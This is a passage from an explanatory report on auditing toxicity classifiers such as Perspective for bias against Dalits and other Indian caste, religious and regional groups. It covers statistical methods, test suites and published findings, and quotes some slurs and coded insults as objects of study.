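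*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that treating labels as reliable is a significant assumption. It tries to limit the risk by using a large set of comments with many ratings each, and artificial sentences written to be clearly toxic or clearly non-toxic. Extra ratings cancel out random mistakes, but they don't help if most raters make the same mistake. For caste, an auditor could recruit raters from several castes and calculate the gap separately from each group's labels. If the gap appears with Dalit raters' labels and disappears with Brahmin raters' labels, the auditor should report both results, because an average would hide the disagreement.

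### Paired sentences and long lists of terms

The standard error above applies to two separate sets of posts. A swap test uses each sentence twice, so the two results are linked. For example, a sentence that contains an obscenity may score above the threshold whichever caste it names. The auditor therefore needs a paired test, which compares each sentence with its own swapped version.

Suppose the auditor writes 1,000 harmless sentences, each with a Dalit and a Brahmin version, and gets these results:

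| Result | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Classifier flags both versions | 38 |
| Classifier flags only the Dalit version | 82 |
| Classifier flags only the Brahmin version | 2 |
| Classifier flags neither version | 878 |

The totals are the same as before: 120 flags for Dalits and 40 for Brahmins. McNemar's test, a standard paired test, ignores the 916 sentences where both versions had the same result. If the caste name made no difference, the other 84 should split about evenly, with 42 on each side. They split 82 to 2:

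test statistic = (82 − 2)² ÷ (82 + 2) = 76.2

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this result is very strong evidence of a difference. The gap is still 8 points, but its standard error falls to 0.9 and its 95% interval narrows to about 6.3 to 9.7. An auditor who used the formula for separate samples would overstate the uncertainty and, in a smaller audit, might miss a real difference.

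Template sentences can make a sample look larger than it is. An auditor could produce 1,000 pairs by putting 50 first names into 20 templates. If one template contains a word that the classifier associates with abuse, all 50 versions may be flagged. The auditor therefore has closer to 20 independent observations than 1,000, and should calculate the uncertainty by template.

Testing many terms also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 caste names at the usual 5% level, and the classifier treats all of them fairly, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

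1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With 100 names tested at the 5% threshold, the auditor should expect about five false alarms, and the chance of at least one is over 99% if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 names, each result must reach the 0.25% level. The 8-point gap between Dalits and Brahmins would pass easily, since a gap that large has less than a one-in-a-billion probability of arising by chance, but a gap of 2 or 3 points might not pass.

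With hundreds of jatis, the strict Bonferroni correction would hide many real but modest differences. For a first search, an auditor might prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the terms it picks out. The auditor could then retest those terms on new sentences. With either method, the auditor should report how many terms they tried, because the worst result out of 100 is much less surprising than the same result from a single planned test.

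### Measuring bias without choosing a threshold

Two platforms can use the same classifier with different thresholds, and the gap between groups may be large at one threshold and small at the other. Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw designed measures that use the classifier's scores directly, without a threshold. Three of them are versions of AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means every abusive post scores higher than every harmless post, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

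The auditor sorts the posts by whether they are abusive and whether they name the group, then calculates:

Subgroup AUC = chance that an abusive post naming the group scores higher than a harmless post naming it

BPSN AUC = chance that an abusive post not naming the group scores higher than a harmless post naming it

BNSP AUC = chance that an abusive post naming the group scores higher than a harmless post not naming it

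BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP stands for "background negative, subgroup positive". "Positive" means abusive, and the background is all the posts that don't name the group. A low BPSN AUC indicates false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC indicates false negatives.

The other two measures, the Average Equality Gaps (AEG), compare posts of the same kind:

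Positive AEG = ½ − chance that an abusive post not naming the group scores higher than an abusive post naming it

Negative AEG = ½ − chance that a harmless post not naming the group scores higher than a harmless post naming it

Both range from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero means that neither set tends to score higher, and a positive value means that posts naming the group tend to score higher.

Twelve invented scores are enough to show how the measures work:

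| | Posts naming Dalits | Posts not naming Dalits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.30, 0.65, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 |
| Abusive | 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 |

For the BPSN AUC, the auditor compares each abusive post that doesn't name Dalits with each harmless post that does, which makes nine pairs. The abusive post at 0.60 outscores one of the harmless posts, the one at 0.75 outscores two, and the one at 0.90 outscores all three. That is six out of nine. Doing the same for the other measures gives:

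Subgroup AUC = 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89

BPSN AUC = 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67

BNSP AUC = 9 ÷ 9 = 1.00

Positive AEG = 0.5 − 3 ÷ 9 = 0.17

Negative AEG = 0.5 − 0 ÷ 9 = 0.50

The low BPSN AUC shows that harmless posts about Dalits often outscore real abuse, so no threshold can separate the two.

Borkan and colleagues found an example in an early version of Perspective. On artificial sentences containing "homosexual", the Subgroup AUC was 0.98 but the BPSN AUC was only 0.43. The classifier was very good at separating abusive from harmless sentences when all of them contained the word. But it gave the harmless ones such high abuse scores that they usually ranked above abusive sentences about other groups. An auditor who calculated only the Subgroup AUC would have found almost nothing wrong.

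These measures are also robust when the share of abusive posts differs between groups, which is useful for caste names that appear mainly in insults. But they can miss problems that matter on a platform. In one simulation, Borkan and colleagues raised all of a group's scores moderately. The BPSN AUC was still 0.99, because almost every abusive post still scored higher than the harmless ones, while both equality gaps rose to 0.42. A platform with a badly placed threshold could wrongly flag many of that group's posts despite the high AUC. In another simulation, the group's scores had the same average but were more spread out, and none of the five measures showed a problem. An auditor should therefore also report the error rates at the threshold the platform uses.

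The results also depend on the type of test data. Borkan and colleagues ran the same measures on 77,000 template sentences and on 1.8 million real comments, 450,000 of which had labels for the identities they mentioned. They found more bias, and more variation between groups, in the real comments. Human raters could also recognise a reference to a group without an identity term, such as "same-sex marriage", which a word search would miss. The identity labels included Hindu, Muslim, Christian and Buddhist but no caste, so an auditor would have to relabel the comments to study caste.

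### Ready-made test suites

A functional test suite is a large set of short sentences, grouped by the skill each one tests. The best-known one for English is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). *HateCheck* draws its 29 tests from a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Of these tests, 18 use hateful sentences, such as direct threats, and 11 use harmless sentences that resemble them, such as replies that quote hate speech to condemn it.

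Most of HateCheck's 3,728 sentences come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", which the researchers filled with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Muslims are the only religious group. No caste group is included, and HateCheck's definition of hate speech doesn't list caste as a protected characteristic, so a classifier could get a perfect score without recognising any casteist insults.

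The suite has two Hindi versions. One comes from *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), which extended the suite to ten languages, with seven target groups in each. Its Hindi sentences are in Latin script, and one target is lower-caste people, referred to as "shudra". That word names the lowest varna, so it does not cover Dalits. A model that the researchers had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese wrongly flagged 60% of the positive Hindi statements about groups as hateful. This shows how badly a classifier can do in a language it was not trained to moderate, but the figure combines all seven groups, so it does not give an error rate for caste.

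Das, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *HateCheckHIn*, included more caste terms. Their 5,884 sentences cover ten targets: Hindus, Muslims, Dalits, "lower caste" people, women, homosexuals, eunuchs, Bangladeshis, Pakistanis and the British. They kept 28 of the HateCheck tests and added six for the ways people mix Hindi and English, such as typing Hindi in Roman letters. They tested Perspective in December 2021, along with two models that they had trained on Hindi tweets from research competitions called HASOC and CONSTRAINT. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each one classified correctly:

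| Sentences | Perspective | HASOC model | CONSTRAINT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences about Dalits | 53.7 | 61.9 | 56.6 |
| All sentences about "lower caste" people | 58.5 | 52.3 | 40.9 |
| All sentences about Hindus | 63.2 | 60.2 | 71.6 |
| All sentences about Muslims | 70.5 | 64.2 | 71.2 |
| Neutral statements, all ten targets | 96.7 | 26.2 | 81.4 |
| Positive statements, all ten targets | 96.3 | 27.3 | 69.0 |

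Perspective was 17 points less accurate on sentences about Dalits than on those about Muslims. Its low score for Dalits probably comes mostly from abuse that it missed, rather than harmless sentences that it flagged. The last two rows show that it passed more than 96% of the neutral and positive statements about all the groups. The HASOC model was more accurate than Perspective on sentences about Dalits, but it flagged nearly three-quarters of the neutral statements about the ten targets.

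Accuracy is misleading here because 76% of the sentences in the suite are hateful. A program that flagged every sentence would score 76%, while Perspective, the best of the three classifiers, scored 63.9%. An auditor who uses the suite should report results for hateful and harmless sentences separately for each target. The sample of harmless sentences would still be small, because the suite has only 210 neutral and 300 positive statements, or about 51 per target if they are evenly divided. If a classifier flagged 5 of the 51 about Dalits, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate would run from about 4% to 21%.

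*HateCheckHIn* also can't show whether a classifier favours dominant castes, because its targets include none of them. SC, ST and OBC are missing too. An auditor could add these terms to the templates, but some tests rest on assumptions that don't fit caste. Like the English original, the suite labels abuse of a profession as non-hateful, but an insult to "dhobis" may be aimed at the caste. It also gives "We Adivasis will keep fighting for our rights" as an example of a reclaimed slur, although Adivasi is an ordinary name that many tribal people use for themselves.

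Local experts could catch such problems before anyone uses the tests. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version for Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, drew on sociologists and linguists from each country. A caste version would need similar help from several Indian regions, preferably including people who have had the insults used against them.

Passing a test suite is weak evidence that a classifier is fair. Röttger and colleagues say of the original HateCheck that a good result shows only that the classifier lacks the specific weakness tested. Each test sentence also stands alone, so a suite cannot test whether a classifier understands an insult that depends on the previous post.

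### Posts about a group and posts by its members

All the audits so far concern posts about a group. A classifier can also make more mistakes on posts by members of a group, whatever they are writing about. A Dalit student might write about cricket using regional spellings that often cause classifier errors, and an audit of posts containing the word "Dalit" would miss the problem. Many posts that name Dalits are written by other people, so an 8-point gap for those posts doesn't mean that Dalit users face an 8-point gap.

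Researchers have mostly studied posts about groups, rather than posts by their members, because the data is easier to get. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that text collections often don't record the writer's social group, and that inferring it raises privacy concerns. Garg and colleagues point out that knowing who wrote a post may help raters recognise a harmless use of a seemingly offensive term, but may also trigger their prejudices.

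An auditor who wants to study authors could try to infer their caste from their names. In October 2026, Dasanaike published new tests of how well language models do this. Each model received a person's name and district and had to choose between SC, ST, OBC and general category. The names came from the same kinds of record, Bihar land records and Rajasthan village heads, as in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, an earlier version of the work. That version used 300 names from each state, 75 per category, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model in the new tests, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, had these accuracy rates:

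| Category | Bihar | Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|
| SC | 93.3% | 56.0% |
| ST | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| OBC | 68.0% | 61.3% |
| General | 72.0% | 46.7% |
| Overall | 75.3% | 57.7% |

Other models did worse overall. DeepSeek-V4 correctly classified 64.0% of the names from Bihar and 39.0% of those from Rajasthan. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 27.3% in Rajasthan, barely better than guessing. It identified 97.3% of the ST names there but no more than 6% of the names in any other category, so it must have labelled nearly every name as ST.

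Mistakes like these would distort an audit by author. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 12% of harmless posts by SC authors and 4% of those by everyone else. The auditor has to guess each author's caste. Of the authors the auditor labels SC, 70% really are, and so are 15% of the authors labelled as other. (These figures are invented too.) The auditor would then measure:

rate for authors labelled SC = 0.70 × 12% + 0.30 × 4% = 9.6%

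rate for authors labelled other = 0.15 × 12% + 0.85 × 4% = 5.2%

measured gap = 9.6 − 5.2 = 4.4 points, instead of 8

This calculation assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to how often the classifier flags someone, but they may be related. Dalits who keep a recognisable surname may also write about caste more openly, and the classifier may flag them more often for it. The audit would then identify those authors as Dalit but miss those with less distinctive names, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

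Dasanaike found errors of this kind in American data, where the voters' real race was known. When he used a language model's guesses about race to estimate differences between white voters and other groups, the estimates were off by an average of 2.1 points for turnout and neighbourhood income, and by 10.8 points for party registration. A larger sample would not have corrected these errors, and the standard error in the worked audit would not reflect them, because it depends only on the number of posts.

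An audit might work better in Bihar than in Rajasthan, but the auditor would still need a sample of people whose caste they know, to check how often the guesses about caste are wrong and whether the mistakes are related to flagging. Many people on social media also use nicknames or leave out their surnames, which makes their caste harder to guess.

The privacy risk is greatest where the method is most accurate. A file that lists users by inferred caste would help anyone who wanted to harass Dalits, and some people drop a caste surname so that strangers can't identify their caste. Wrong guesses can also expose people to abuse meant for another caste. Using a commercial model means sending the names to an outside company. An auditor can avoid that by running an open model such as DeepSeek-V4 on their own computers, but that model was much less accurate, and the resulting file would be just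 as sensitive.

A safer approach is to ask volunteers to state their caste and share their moderation history, and to publish only totals for each group. People who have had posts removed are probably more likely to volunteer, so the measured removal rates may be too high. If that tendency is stronger in some castes than in others, the measured gap between them will also be wrong.

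## What have tests found for Indian religious, regional and caste terms?

Tests in English show that the name of a religion or region can raise a harmless sentence's abuse score. Researchers have tested caste names much less. The most direct results for caste come from tests in Hindi, in which Google's Perspective API missed a great deal of abuse aimed at Dalits but rarely flagged friendly or neutral mentions of any group. Most of the evidence comes from versions of Perspective that are about five years old.

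### Finding words that mislead a classifier

An auditor who runs a swap test has to choose which words to test, and may not think of the ones that cause problems. Ghosh and colleagues searched for such words automatically in 73 million tweets from 2018 and 2019, posted in India (11.6 million), Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. They used Perspective's scores to divide the tweets into toxic and non-toxic, then looked for words that were unusually common in the toxic tweets.

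Rare words can look suspicious by chance, so the team took the uncertainty of each comparison into account. Suppose a word appears 300 times in a million words of toxic tweets and 1,000 times in ten million words of non-toxic ones. (These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the team's adjustment for how common each word is in general.)

ratio of rates = 300 per million ÷ 100 per million = 3

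natural logarithm of the ratio = 1.10

standard error = √(1 ÷ 300 + 1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.066

z-score = 1.10 ÷ 0.066 = 16.7

A word that appears only 3 times in the toxic tweets and 10 times in the others has the same ratio, but its z-score is 1.7, so the ratio could easily be due to chance.

Ordinary obscenities score well on this measure in every country. To find words particular to India, the team sampled an equal number of toxic tweets from each country and kept the words that appeared in the Indian tweets more often than chance would explain. That left 666 terms, including "muslims", "goons" and "presstitutes", an insult for journalists that combines "press" and "prostitutes".

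A word can be on this list for two reasons. Perspective may react to the word itself, or the word may simply appear in tweets that are toxic for other reasons. To tell these apart, the team put each noun and name into 33 template sentences in place of "person" and recorded the new scores. The original templates ranged from "The person is there", which scored 0.05, to "Person sucks", which scored 0.89. The team then used k-means clustering, a standard way of grouping similar items, to put together words that changed the scores in similar ways. They settled on four clusters:

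| Effect on the template scores | Indian examples |
|---|---|
| Raised them, mostly in the middle of the range | muslim, hindu, christian, pakistani, feminist, communist |
| Raised nearly all of them to a very high level | bastards, morons, scumbag |
| Raised low scores but had less effect on high ones | presstitute, terrorist, corrupt, kutta (Hindi for "dog") |
| Changed them very little | journalist, wife, mullah, congi (a slur for supporters of the Congress party) |

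The last cluster contains both harmless words that Perspective rightly didn't flag and insults that it missed, and the scores alone can't separate them. The researchers therefore recruited 25 raters in each country except Jamaica, where they could not find any. Each rater labelled 60 words as inoffensive, sometimes offensive, highly offensive or unknown. Ten of the words were controls, and the team discarded the answers of anyone who got more than three of them wrong. Each country's raters covered 250 words, with five ratings per word.

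Indian raters found the words in the first cluster no more offensive than those in the last, even though the first cluster affected Perspective's scores and the last did not. They rated the "presstitute" cluster as more offensive than either, but less offensive than the strong insults. On this evidence, Perspective was too sensitive to the names of groups and not sensitive enough to some Indian insults.

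The conclusion about group names needs some caution, because the raters judged words on their own and Perspective scored them in sentences. Ten of the 33 templates are neutral and 23 are hostile. Replacing "person" with the name of a group can make a hostile sentence much worse. "A person disgusts me" is odd and rude, but "A Muslim disgusts me" is hate speech, and a good classifier should score it higher. Group names made the most difference in templates with middling scores, all of which are hostile. Some of the rise in scores that the researchers treated as bias was therefore probably correct, so harmless sentences are better evidence of bias.

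### Religious and regional names

Ghosh and colleagues also printed a few pairs of sentences with Perspective's scores, and in two of them both versions are harmless:

| Sentence | Score | Changed version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 | "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 |
| A prayer for mercy on people who are suffering | 0.36 | The same prayer for Muslims | 0.67 |

A Tamilian is a person from the Tamil-speaking south of India. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective would flag both changed versions and neither original. A platform that sent moderators only comments scoring above 0.7 would let the prayer through but still send "You are a Tamilian!" for review.

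The first pair is a fair comparison because both terms are regional names. But it tests only one sentence, "You are a ...!", and many insults take the same form. A classifier that hasn't learned the word "Tamilian" may treat the sentence as an insult because of its form. If so, the scores for "You are a Punjabi!" and "You are a Bengali!" would depend on how well Perspective had learned those words, rather than on any association with Tamils. Testing the names of all the Indian states, along with a few invented place names, would help separate the two explanations.

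The second pair compares a religious group with people in general, so it shows that mentioning Muslims raised the score but can't show that Perspective treated Muslims worse than Hindus or Christians. All three names were in the same cluster, which suggests that Perspective reacted to religious names generally. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit of commercial moderation services, similarly found that "hindu" was among the words that contributed most to false positives on one set of test sentences, along with "gay", "jews" and "disabled".

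The problem also appears outside Google's product. Ghosh and colleagues trained their own abuse classifier on public comments labelled by Jigsaw, and their search found 150 suspect words, including "muslim" and "liberal". All 150 had also come up in the search with Perspective. For the cluster of group names, the Negative AEG averaged 0.27, which means that a harmless comment containing one of these words scored higher than a harmless comment without it in about 77% of comparisons.

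Bhatt and colleagues compared how a model scored the sentiment of sentences naming different Indian religions, with lower scores meaning more negative sentiment. They collected 1,200 sentences from Indian news and magazine articles, 200 for each of six names: Hindu, Muslim, Christian, Sikh, Buddhist and Jain. They then put each of the six names into every sentence and measured how the scores changed. "Muslim" and "Hindu" lowered the scores, and "Jain" and "Christian" raised them.

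Hindus are a large majority in India and Muslims the largest minority, so vulnerability alone does not explain the model's associations. One possible explanation is that news and online arguments about religious violence often mention Hindus and Muslims together, and mention Jains much less. An auditor who tested only whether a classifier was harsher on minorities could miss an error that affects Hindus.

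For regions, Bhatt and colleagues used 357 sentences of the same kind, such as one saying that Gujarati people love food. The terms for Mizoram, a small and mostly Christian state in the north-east, and Telangana, in the south, had some of the most negative effects, while those for Rajasthan and Gujarat had some of the most positive. The Mizoram result fits the well-documented prejudice that people from the north-east face elsewhere in India. The Telangana result is harder to explain, but the model may have picked up the tone of news about the long and sometimes violent campaign before Telangana became a separate state in 2014.

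### Caste names

None of the Indian examples that Ghosh and colleagues printed is the name of a major caste. The closest is "chutiya", a Hindi insult spelled almost the same as Chutia, the name of the Assamese community. The examples are only some of the 666 terms, so the full list may contain caste names, but the published study doesn't show how Perspective scored "Dalit", "Brahmin" or "Chamar".

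The method was probably also worse at finding caste insults because it started from tweets that Perspective had already scored as toxic. It could find an insult that Perspective didn't recognise only if people often used it alongside words that Perspective did recognise. Hindi obscenities meet this condition because people often use them with other obscenities, including English ones, but "quotawala" in an otherwise polite sentence doesn't. The team also removed hashtags before the analysis, so the search would have missed any caste insult that people mostly wrote as a hashtag. The team warned that upper castes may have been over-represented among the raters, who therefore might not have been the best people to judge a caste insult if one had reached them.

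Bhatt and colleagues also tested seven caste terms: Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya, Shudra, Dalit, SC/ST and OBC. They used the same method as for religion, with 150 sentences per term, or 1,050 in total, each in seven versions. "OBC" and "Dalit" had significant negative effects on the sentiment score.

This is one of the few published swap tests on caste, but it tests sentiment analysis, not abuse detection. A sentiment model should score "The Dalit family lost everything in the fire" as negative because the sentence is sad, but an abuse classifier should give it a very low abuse score.

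The result is a reason to suspect that some abuse classifiers have similar negative associations. The sentiment model was a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained first on general English text and then on film reviews. Few film reviews mention Dalits or OBCs, so these associations probably came from the general text. Ghosh and colleagues also built their abuse classifier on DistilBERT, and other developers may have done the same. Such a classifier starts with those associations, although training on labelled comments may weaken or strengthen them.

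Another possible cause of the OBC result is that DistilBERT never learned what "OBC" means and was reacting to an unfamiliar string of letters. Running the same sentences with a few meaningless abbreviations in place of "OBC" would be an easy way to check.

Stereotypes about caste have also been hard to collect. Bhatt and colleagues asked six Indian annotators which traits and jobs society associates with different groups, and got usable results for region and religion. For example, five of the six said society associates Muslims with being butchers. Their answers about caste were unreliable, possibly because they did not know enough about the lives of marginalised castes. A company that hired a similar group to label casteist posts would probably have the same problem.

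### What the Hindi tests reveal about Dalits

The most direct figures on how an actual abuse classifier handles caste come from *HateCheckHIn*, where Perspective was 17 points less accurate on sentences about Dalits than on those about Muslims. Other figures that Das and colleagues published can be used to estimate how much of the abuse of Dalits Perspective missed.

The suite has 583 sentences about Dalits, and Perspective got 313 right and 270 wrong. It also has 1,090 harmless template sentences spread over ten groups. If the templates cover each group equally, 109 of them are about Dalits. There are 60 other harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but Perspective passed all of those. So even if it wrongly flagged every one of the 109, most of its errors must have been missed abuse:

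missed abuse, at least = 270 − 109 = 161 sentences

hateful sentences about Dalits, at most = 583 − 109 = 474

share missed, at least = 161 ÷ 474 = 34%

The true share of hateful sentences about Dalits that Perspective missed was probably higher. Perspective wrongly flagged about 231 of the 1,090 harmless sentences, or 23 per group if the errors were spread evenly. On that assumption, it missed about 247 of the 474 hateful sentences about Dalits, or 52%, and about 31% of those about Muslims.

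Perspective did even worse on sentences about the British, with an accuracy of 51.1%, and best on those about homosexuals, with 79.6%. This suggests that it was better at recognising abuse of groups that are common targets in its training data. Hindi speakers do insult the British, but the British can't be a frequent target of online abuse in most countries, and Dalits are a frequent target mainly in South Asia. When a classifier learns to link a group's name with abuse, it flags more harmless posts but also catches more real attacks on the group. Perspective may have lacked that link for "Dalit" in Hindi. If so, it would have flagged few harmless posts about Dalits but also given them little protection.

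Perspective wrongly flagged only 18 of the 510 neutral and positive statements (3.5%), but that total covers all ten groups, so it doesn't show that harmless mentions of each group were safe. If all 18 errors concerned Dalits, Perspective would have flagged 35% of the neutral and positive statements about them. Nothing suggests that the errors were so concentrated, but the published figures don't exclude it.

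Perspective was much worse on sentences that condemned hatred. It wrongly flagged 70% of the 150 sentences that quoted a hateful remark to reject it, and 41% of the 180 that referred to one more directly. The model that Röttger and colleagues tested on the Hindi sentences in *Multilingual HateCheck* wrongly flagged 83% and 86% of the same two kinds. Neither result is specific to caste, but Dalits who quote casteist remarks may lose more posts because of this error than because they use the word "Dalit".

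Script made a large difference too. When Das and colleagues wrote hateful Hindi sentences in Roman letters, Perspective detected only 25% of them. It detected 9% when the slur was in Hindi script and the rest of the sentence was in Roman letters, and 93% of direct threats written entirely in Hindi script. Someone could therefore probably have insulted Dalits undetected by writing in Roman letters, without using a code word.

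These tests date from December 2021. Later figures for caste terms in a working moderation classifier are hard to find. An audit of a current system would be more useful than further analysis of the 2021 tests.

### Insults in real posts

Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek (2023), in *Ethical scaling for content moderation*, used real posts rather than the sentences researchers make up for test suites. In their project, AI4Dignity, 13 professional fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collected 20,297 hostile passages from social media. Some of the fact-checkers belonged to the castes, ethnic groups or sexual minorities that the passages attacked. About 5,000 passages came from India. Most of those targeted religious minorities, and 853 targeted historically oppressed castes.

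The fact-checkers sorted the passages into three levels. Derogatory speech is uncivil, but platforms should not necessarily remove it. Exclusionary speech implies that a vulnerable group doesn't belong, and platforms should consider removing it. Dangerous speech could set off violence, and platforms should remove it immediately. The researchers then put the passages through Perspective, which gave these average toxicity scores:

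| Passages | Number | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| English, from Kenya | 2,680 | 0.42 |
| English, from India | 804 | 0.48 |
| Hindi | 2,755 | 0.51 |
| Hindi mixed with English | 1,162 | 0.51 |
| German | 4,903 | 0.64 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 5,036 | 0.84 |

Udupa and colleagues saw this as a sign that Perspective works less well for countries such as India and Kenya. That may be right, but the passages were not equivalent, since the Brazilian ones scored 0.79 for profanity and the English ones from India only 0.29. If the Brazilian fact-checkers mostly collected swearing and the Indian ones mostly slurs and insinuations, any classifier that relied on swear words would produce a gap like this, even if it handled both languages equally well.

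A comparison within Hindi partly avoids this problem. The derogatory passages averaged 0.53, the exclusionary ones 0.46 and the dangerous ones 0.57. Perspective therefore scored the exclusionary passages, which platforms should consider removing, lower on average than the derogatory ones, which they could leave up. The dangerous passages scored only slightly higher than the derogatory ones. At least 19% of the dangerous passages must have scored below 0.7, because their average would have been higher if more than 81% had scored 0.7 or above. The real share was probably much larger.

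The fact-checkers often disagreed about the levels. Agreement between pairs from the same country averaged 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is low, so the comparison between levels is rough, though the researchers note that similar projects have had comparable results. The project collected no harmless posts, so it could not measure false positives. The researchers also did not publish separate scores for passages about Dalits and passages about Muslims.

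Udupa and colleagues found that Perspective missed Indian passages that mocked Muslims and Dalits through characters from mythology, hashtags, puns and in-jokes. These passages contained no common hateful words and scored below 0.1, which is about what Perspective gave "You are a person". The Indian passages in general were full of such codes. For example, people wrote "Ola Uber", the names of two taxi apps, because together they sound a little like *Allahu Akbar*.

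*Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, records how the fact-checkers worked out what such phrases meant. One argued that "Bhimte", the insult for Dalits, turns any sentence into hate speech because nobody can use it innocently. Blocking every post that contains the word would remove this abuse, but it would also remove posts by Dalits who report being called it.

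A blocklist would also fail completely on *ke naam par*, an ordinary Hindi phrase meaning "in the name of". One fact-checker read it as nationalist rhetoric, as in "in the name of the nation", and saw nothing hostile in it. A second explained that people also use it to insult Scheduled Castes, by implying that they take jobs and places at medical and engineering colleges "in the name of" their caste. If a professional Indian fact-checker can miss the insult, a classifier trained on labels from randomly chosen raters will almost certainly miss it too.

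### How South Asians write

Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Suum Cuique*, studied posts by members of five communities, including South Asians, rather than posts about them. They trained a model on about 100,000 Reddit comments, half from a South Asian forum and half from forums of the other communities. The model scored comments by how closely they resembled the South Asian ones. The researchers considered a comment typical if it scored at least 0.85, and about 61% of new comments from the South Asian forum did.

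The researchers reasoned that members of a community discourage language that offends them, so typical comments should seldom be offensive. Among the comments that an abuse classifier flags, the most typical should therefore have the lowest abuse scores. The researchers tested Perspective and two classifiers from a research competition, and concluded that two of the three were biased against South Asians. Perspective was the most biased on average across all five communities.

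The researchers then chose 78 comments typical of the South Asian forum that the classifiers had confidently flagged. Two South Asian Reddit users read them. Both rejected the flag in 60 cases, both accepted it in 3, and they disagreed on the other 15. Many of the comments used swear words without attacking anyone, including one about biryani, the rice dish. The two users also read 23 tweets that human raters had labelled offensive for a widely used training dataset, and both rejected the label for 19.

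The researchers picked comments on which they expected the classifiers to be wrong, so the 77% rejection rate is not a false positive rate for South Asians. It also rests on the judgments of only two readers. The finding still shows that at least some confident flags were plainly mistaken, and that ordinary swearing caused many of them.

Their results for training data are harder to interpret. In data from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, the model classified 25.4% of the posts that raters had labelled as hateful as typical of the South Asian forum. Khalid and colleagues treat this as bias against South Asians in the labels, but they did not separate writing style from topic. A hateful Gab post about Muslims or Indian immigrants might resemble the forum's comments because both mention Muslims and Indians. The label would then be correct, and the resemblance would not show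 bias.

For caste, the assumption is also doubtful. If most members of a forum come from dominant castes, jokes about reservation may be common there and nobody may object. The model would learn that such jokes are typical, and an auditor using this method would count flagging them as a mistake. The method would need a separate model for Dalit forums, and enough comments from those forums to train it.

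Bhatt and colleagues compared sentiment scores for 266 sentences containing features of Indian English, such as the "only" in "I was there yesterday only", with scores for versions without the feature. Some scores rose and others fell, with no overall tendency to treat Indian English as more negative. Different features may therefore cause different errors, which an average over all of them could hide.

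### Caste associations in newer language models

More recent studies of caste mostly test general-purpose language models rather than abuse classifiers. *FairI Tales* (2025) tested a range of models on Indian identities. In a judgement task, the models were on average biased against Dalits and Chamars and in favour of Brahmins and Iyengars, a Brahmin community of southern India. They were also biased against people from Bihar, Haryana, Jharkhand and the north-east. They tended to treat larger religious groups less favourably than smaller ones such as Jains and Buddhists, much as in the sentiment test.

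*Sima AIunty*, the audit of matchmaking, found that differences between castes persisted even when researchers told models to disregard caste labels and refuse biased viewpoints. With Llama, Meta's model, the instruction reduced the advantage of couples from the same caste, but couples whose castes were close in rank still had an advantage over those further apart. The results for GPT, Gemini and Llama depended mainly on how the two people's castes related to each other, while those for a small version of Qwen depended mostly on the candidate's caste alone.

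These findings don't prove that the models would be biased moderators, since a model may apply a stereotype when rating marriage candidates but not when judging posts. It is also unclear which error a stereotype would cause. A model that associates Dalits with abuse and low status might wrongly flag "My sister is a Dalit lawyer", or it might pass a demeaning remark about Dalits as a statement of fact. The association could also improve moderation, since detecting what is wrong with the remark about the quotawala surgeon requires knowledge of the stereotype that Dalits are incompetent. Only a test with actual moderation instructions could show which of these happens.

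### The end of Perspective

Perspective is still available but will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It will not help users move to another service.

Das and colleagues noted when they tested Perspective that its developers updated the model regularly, so the published scores may not describe the current version. "You are a Tamilian!", for example, may no longer score 0.74. Someone who already has access could check this in an afternoon. They could also fill the most obvious gap in the evidence by putting the seven caste terms from the sentiment study into the 33 templates, which would take only 231 requests. From January, researchers outside Google will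 no longer be able to do this or repeat any of the earlier tests on Perspective.

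## How should a classifier treat arguments about reservation, and how could that be tested?

No published study appears to measure how an abuse classifier treats words used to argue about reservation, such as "quota", "merit" and "quotawala". The closest result is the test in which "OBC" lowered a model's scores, but OBC is the name of a category and the model scored sentiment, not abuse. *HateDay* lists the targets of five Indian hate-speech datasets, which include caste, religion, gender and politics but not reservation. Classifiers may flag too many posts about reservation, miss too much abuse of the people who use it, or do both.

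### The same words in very different posts

In Indian English, "reservation" can also mean a booked seat on a train. Indian Railways divides seats into quotas, including a ladies' quota and one for last-minute bookings, and a "general" coach has no reserved seats. "No reservation, so I'm travelling general again" is a complaint about a train journey. Hindi has the same ambiguity, because *aarakshan* means both the policy and the booking.

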